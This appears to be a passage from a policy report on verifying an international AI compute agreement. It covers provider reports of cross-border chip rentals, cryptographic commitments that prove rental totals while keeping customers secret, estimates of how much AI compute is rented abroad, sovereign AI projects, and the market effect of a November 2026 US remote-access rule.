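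The customer could also sign each month's record electronically. The provider then could not invent a rental by a real Chinese firm without forging the firm's signature, which would address one of China's main fears. A signature would not help if the customer and provider both wanted to hide the rental. The agreement would also need a rule for parties that refuse to reveal a committed record. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation.

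### Totals without customer names

To make a basic comparison with China's declaration, the verifier needs only the total capacity that Chinese customers rent in each host state. Providers could report 45,000 H100-equivalents for China without naming the customers. This would protect companies from competitors and make the reports less useful for blacklisting them. But the verifier would have to trust the provider to assign each customer to the right country, and would have no contract to look up if the totals disagreed. Where only one Chinese company rents in a country, the total would also reveal that company's use.

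A different kind of commitment can tie a total to individual records that remain secret. For a customer renting *x* chips, the provider publishes

C = g<sup>x</sup>h<sup>r</sup>,

where *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical group and *r* is again random. Multiplying the commitments for several customers adds the numbers in the exponents. If three customers rent 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000 chips, the product is

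g<sup>10,000</sup>h<sup>r₁+r₂+r₃</sup>.

The provider can reveal the total of 10,000 and the sum of the random numbers, and the verifier can confirm that they fit the three commitments without learning what any customer rents. Each commitment also needs a proof that its number isn't negative. Otherwise, a provider could cancel out a hidden rental of 4,000 chips with an entry of −4,000.

This proves that the provider added its own entries correctly. If the total differed from the one China declared, the verifier could ask to see individual records, starting with the largest, while the rest stayed secret. But the verifier would still have to trust that the provider had entered every customer under the right country.

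Measurements from the machines could reduce this dependence on the provider's word, but a rival might not trust the measuring equipment either. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips, and suggest external devices that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's computations without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It does not cover undeclared compute, and the evidence would not show who was renting the chips.

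## Is enough AI compute still rented across borders for the check to matter?

Provider reports can check only the compute that providers rent to foreign customers. That is probably around a tenth of the world's AI compute, though nobody has measured it. The share varies widely. It is over a third for China, probably small for the largest American developers, and close to 100% for a country with no AI data centres of its own.

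### The coverage fraction

In the earlier equations, R<sub>BC</sub> is the capacity in host state B that providers rent to entities from customer state C, and T<sub>B</sub> is B's inventory. The coverage fraction f adds up R over all pairs of different states and divides it by the world's total inventory:

f = ΣR<sub>BC</sub> ÷ ΣT<sub>B</sub>

A French firm that rents chips in Virginia adds to the numerator of this fraction, but one that rents from Microsoft in Paris does not, because France is then both the host state and the customer state. Google wouldn't add to it either by running its own models on its own chips in Finland, because no customer is renting those chips.

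King's starting figure of 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 is an adequate denominator for the share of AI compute rented across borders. The numerator is harder to estimate because published figures cover who owns the chips, where they are and who the biggest users are, but not who rents from whom.

| Share of world AI compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
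| Owned by companies from there, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | The rest, including smaller US firms |
| Located there, chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Used by companies from there | About 31% (five developers only) | About 14% | Unknown |

The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The locations come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and are based on customs and production data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. China's 14% is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million divided by 20 million. It may be a little too high, because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same dates.

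Chinese companies therefore officially own about 5% of the world's AI compute, but about 10% is located in China, and they use about 14%. Smuggling explains most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Chinese companies officially owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reprinted in the newsletter issue *Weekly*. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips gives 1.82 million, or 9% of the world total. The gap between 10% and 14% is explained by compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

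Chinese rentals are also the only part of the numerator for which anyone has published an estimate, so the rest has to be guessed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but presumably most of it is in the United States. King's calculation leaves around 9 million for all other customers of commercial clouds, including the Chinese ones. The table shows the result if none, 10% or 25% of this other rental crosses a border.

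| H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers | 0.67 million | 1.03 million | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic outside the US | 0 | 0.29 million | 0.73 million |
| All other cross-border customers | 0 | 0.80 million | 1.80 million |
| **Total** | **0.67 million** | **2.12 million** | **4.33 million** |
| **Coverage fraction** | **3%** | **11%** | **22%** |

Only the first row is based on evidence. The low case is almost certainly too low, because firms from other countries do rent abroad. The high case could also be too low if European companies heavily use servers in Virginia.

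Surveys of cloud regions don't narrow this range much, because they show where customers can rent chips but almost nothing about how many chips there are. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. Oxford researchers found accelerators in 132 of the 225 regions they surveyed, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of the 132, or 20%, although it has 72% of the world's AI compute.

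The OECD has also adopted the survey's method. *The geography of AI compute* describes a version covering nine providers that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. The OECD now collects the data automatically, by querying each provider's system for the types of chip on offer in each zone. It can't count the chips because providers don't disclose their capacity through these queries. The data also doesn't yet cover Oracle, whose cluster for ByteDance in Johor is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate.

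### Is the share falling?

No one publishes figures over time on how much compute is rented across borders, and the indirect evidence on whether the share is falling is mixed. One reason to expect a fall is that governments are spending heavily on domestic data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This could raise or lower the coverage fraction, because hyperscalers rent chips to foreign customers but also use many themselves.

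The share of AI compute located outside the United States and China is higher in the newer of two estimates, but the difference could easily come from the methods. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known GPU clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The customs-based estimate from October 2026 leaves 18%. Epoch AI's figures count clusters that researchers know about, while the customs-based estimate follows shipments of chips.

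The growth of American developers probably lowers the fraction of AI compute rented across borders. OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world total, according to Epoch AI. As long as they rent mainly at home, each cluster they add there makes foreign rentals a smaller share of the total, even if foreign customers rent as many chips as before.

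A fall of this kind wouldn't make the check less useful, because its usefulness to a verifier depends on the amount of rented compute relative to the agreement's threshold. That relative amount has probably been rising. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the world's stock doubles from 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents while Chinese firms go on renting 1.03 million. Their share of world compute drops from 5.2% to 2.6%, but at 40% utilisation those chips can still do about 6.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in six months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months needs 15,600 H100s, which is less than 0.1% of today's stock.

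### Sovereign projects, planned and running

"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all that compute replaced foreign rentals, the coverage fraction would shrink quickly.

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
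| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1,000 MW | Announced May 2025; first 200 MW expected in 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Announced May 2025; planned over five years |
| EU gigafactories | Four or five sites, each with about 100,000 chips | Announced February 2025; none appears to be running |
| South Korea's government and four corporate groups | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips | Announced October 2025; delivery over several years |
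| Reliance, India | 1,000 MW | Under construction |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs of various types | Available to Indian users by late 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 GH200s | Running since September 2025 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 H200s | Running since January 2025 |

The sizes of the two Gulf projects come from Perera's newsletter article *The Sovereign AI Stack*, which relays the companies' announcements. The other figures are the governments' and companies' own.

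The projects that are definitely running are small. JUPITER and ABCI 3.0 together have about 30,000 chips of roughly H100 speed, or 0.15% of the world's AI compute. The Korean plan and four European gigafactories would add about 1.65 million H100-equivalents, if each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the rate for a B200. That would be 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but a much smaller share by the time they are finished. The first phase of Stargate UAE could hold around 150,000 H100s, using the earlier figure of 13 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, or perhaps 250,000 H100-equivalents if its chips are as efficient as those at the DayOne campus in Johor.

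A new domestic data centre directly reduces the coverage fraction only if its users would otherwise have rented abroad. Many of JUPITER's users are scientists who might have used a smaller European supercomputer instead. If a French ministry moves from Microsoft's data centre in Paris to a French provider's, the fraction doesn't change. The United States would lose a possible source of records about the ministry, but an agreement could require the French provider to report too.

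### Who owns, operates and uses a "sovereign" site

The label doesn't show whose records would contain the users. The projects below are sorted by who would have them.

| Project | Owner or builder | Operator | Main users | Who could report the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud, Europe | Microsoft | Microsoft | European customers | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | G42, with US partners | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | OpenAI and others | The operators and G42 |
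| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund's company | Humain | Saudi and foreign customers | Humain |
| Telconet's AI factory, Ecuador | Telconet, a telecoms company | Telconet | Local services such as urban safety | Telconet |
| JUPITER | European and German public bodies | A German research centre | European researchers and some companies | The research centre |
| Samsung's share of the Korean chips | Samsung | Samsung | Samsung | Only Samsung, about itself |

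Provider reports would work normally for the first three. In Abu Dhabi they would be essential, because an American company would use a large part of a cluster on Emirati territory. Samsung's chips are the clearest case the reports would miss, since no provider bills a customer for them.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what large American companies sell as AI sovereignty. It concludes that the products often change how a country depends on these companies without ending the dependence. In some sovereign clouds, the American company still owns and runs everything and adds software controls. Microsoft lets customers of such clouds keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so it can't read their data, but it still bills them for using the chips.

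In others, a local company runs the cloud. That company would then normally hold the customer files, and the American supplier might know only how much capacity it had provided. Nvidia's "AI factories" leave even more to the local company. Nvidia supplies a predesigned data centre, often to a national telecoms operator, which then runs it. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such a project. A duty that covered only American cloud companies would miss most of these sites' customers.

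*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who operates data centres outside the United States. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries and weights them by investment, as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
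| US company | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 5% | 0% |
| Company or body from the host state | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 36% | 25% |

US companies therefore account for three-quarters of the AI investment with a known operator. That would give the US government a way to obtain records on a lot of compute outside its territory. However, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before any of the Gulf, European or Korean announcements in the table above. They also probably understate the Chinese share, because China publishes little about its projects.

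The nationality of a data centre's owner or operator doesn't show whether its customers are foreign to the host state. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, at a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. A list of sites by owner would put these chips under Malaysia.

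Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction for the whole AI industry. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one position on Swiss territory. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and find four on Vietnamese territory. They also warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its location is enough to establish that a government controls it.

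### Why foreign rental may persist

Most countries have no AI compute at home to switch to. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) calls countries without public cloud AI compute "Compute Deserts". The later Oxford survey found such compute in only one South American country, Brazil, and only one African country, South Africa. Smaller local providers, which the survey did not cover, could fill some of the gap. But a start-up in Kenya or Peru that needs 1,000 H100s will probably have to rent them abroad. Provider reports would then cover almost everything its country had to declare, although the amounts would rarely matter to an agreement on frontier AI.

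Large contracts also last for years. US hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. The companies will want to keep those data centers in use, and local demand alone may not be enough.

American developers have their own reasons to rent compute abroad. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference, to serve around a billion users worldwide. Placing some of that compute near users gets them answers faster, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. If OpenAI rents chips in Malaysia for this purpose, Malaysia is the host state and the United States is the customer state, just as they would be if it rented the chips for training.

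Sovereign projects could even increase cross-border rental. A government that builds for future domestic demand will have spare chips in the first few years, and foreign AI companies are the obvious customers. Sovereignty policies also differ in how they treat foreign companies. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, which has proposed restricting foreign cloud providers from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which keeps its options open by hosting both Amazon and Alibaba.

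### The market after the November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access is the strongest reason to expect less cross-border rental, at least by Chinese firms. Investors reacted immediately, and shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI compute in both existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (roughly "US takes aim at Southeast Asian data centres").

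*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the effect on contracts. A property consultant in Johor said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data centre project said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

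That estimate comes from one unnamed person and concerns future capacity. The source said operators may have reserved far more electricity than they needed yet in order to lock in the price, and that half of it was meant for Chinese clients. Malaysia's trade minister said in early November that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is around ten times the contracted capacity in Johor that Caijing reported, so many of these megawatts are probably reserved but unused. Cancelling those reservations would lower forecasts of foreign rental but would not change what anyone rents today.

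As of early December, no named Chinese contract appears to have moved or ended because of the rule. Reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips may be an early sign that some will. Operators have until February 2027 to obtain a licence for existing rentals, so many may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Sites with other customers and a broader range of services should be less exposed to the rule.

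Malaysia has told data centres to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that, after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia also advised operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. To follow that advice, operators need to find out who their tenants are.

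The American rule might indirectly help verification. Days before the rule's release, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips, 박 reports. If the law required operators to name their customers, Malaysia would have its own record of foreign use, more than the American rule gives it.

### If China moved half its rented compute home

Suppose Chinese firms replace half of the compute they rent abroad with chips in China. With ChinaTalk's estimates and an unchanged world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the figures would change as follows:

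| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in China | 1.77 million | 2.285 million |
| Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad | 1.03 million | 0.515 million |
| Share of Chinese firms' compute that provider reports could cover | 37% | 18% |
| Chinese rentals as a share of world AI compute | 5.2% | 2.6% |

In the middle estimate above, the worldwide coverage fraction would fall modestly, from 11% to 8%, if nobody else rented the vacated chips. But the verifier would lose half of its independent evidence on China.

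The old chips would stay in Malaysia and elsewhere, because operators could not legally ship them to China without a licence. The providers' next reports should therefore show 515,000 H100-equivalents that are idle or have new customers. The verifier would want to check who owns the largest new customers, in case some are the same Chinese firms under new names.

A verifier would also have to find out where the replacement chips in China came from. King writes that licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 chips, so at least seven customers would have to buy the maximum. Huawei could supply some of the rest, although Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers might supply more. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server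 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If that gap widened while China's declared inventory barely grew, there would be reason to doubt the inventory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US policymakers are increasingly interested in verifying the location of chips remotely. That could help trace American chips but not Huawei's.

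Satellite images and power data could help find the buildings. At 13 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the additional chips would need about 670 megawatts, or more if they were less efficient Chinese models. Epoch AI has already estimated that one large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The same number of chips would be harder to find if they were spread over 50 ordinary-looking buildings.

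After finding the chips, the verifier would still need to know what they were being used for. If the Chinese firms rented them from Alibaba, Alibaba would have the same kinds of invoices and customer files as the provider in Malaysia. But China would be the host, customer and provider state, so comparing the three records would only show whether China's own accounts agreed. Inspectors would have to count the chips and monitor their workloads on site.
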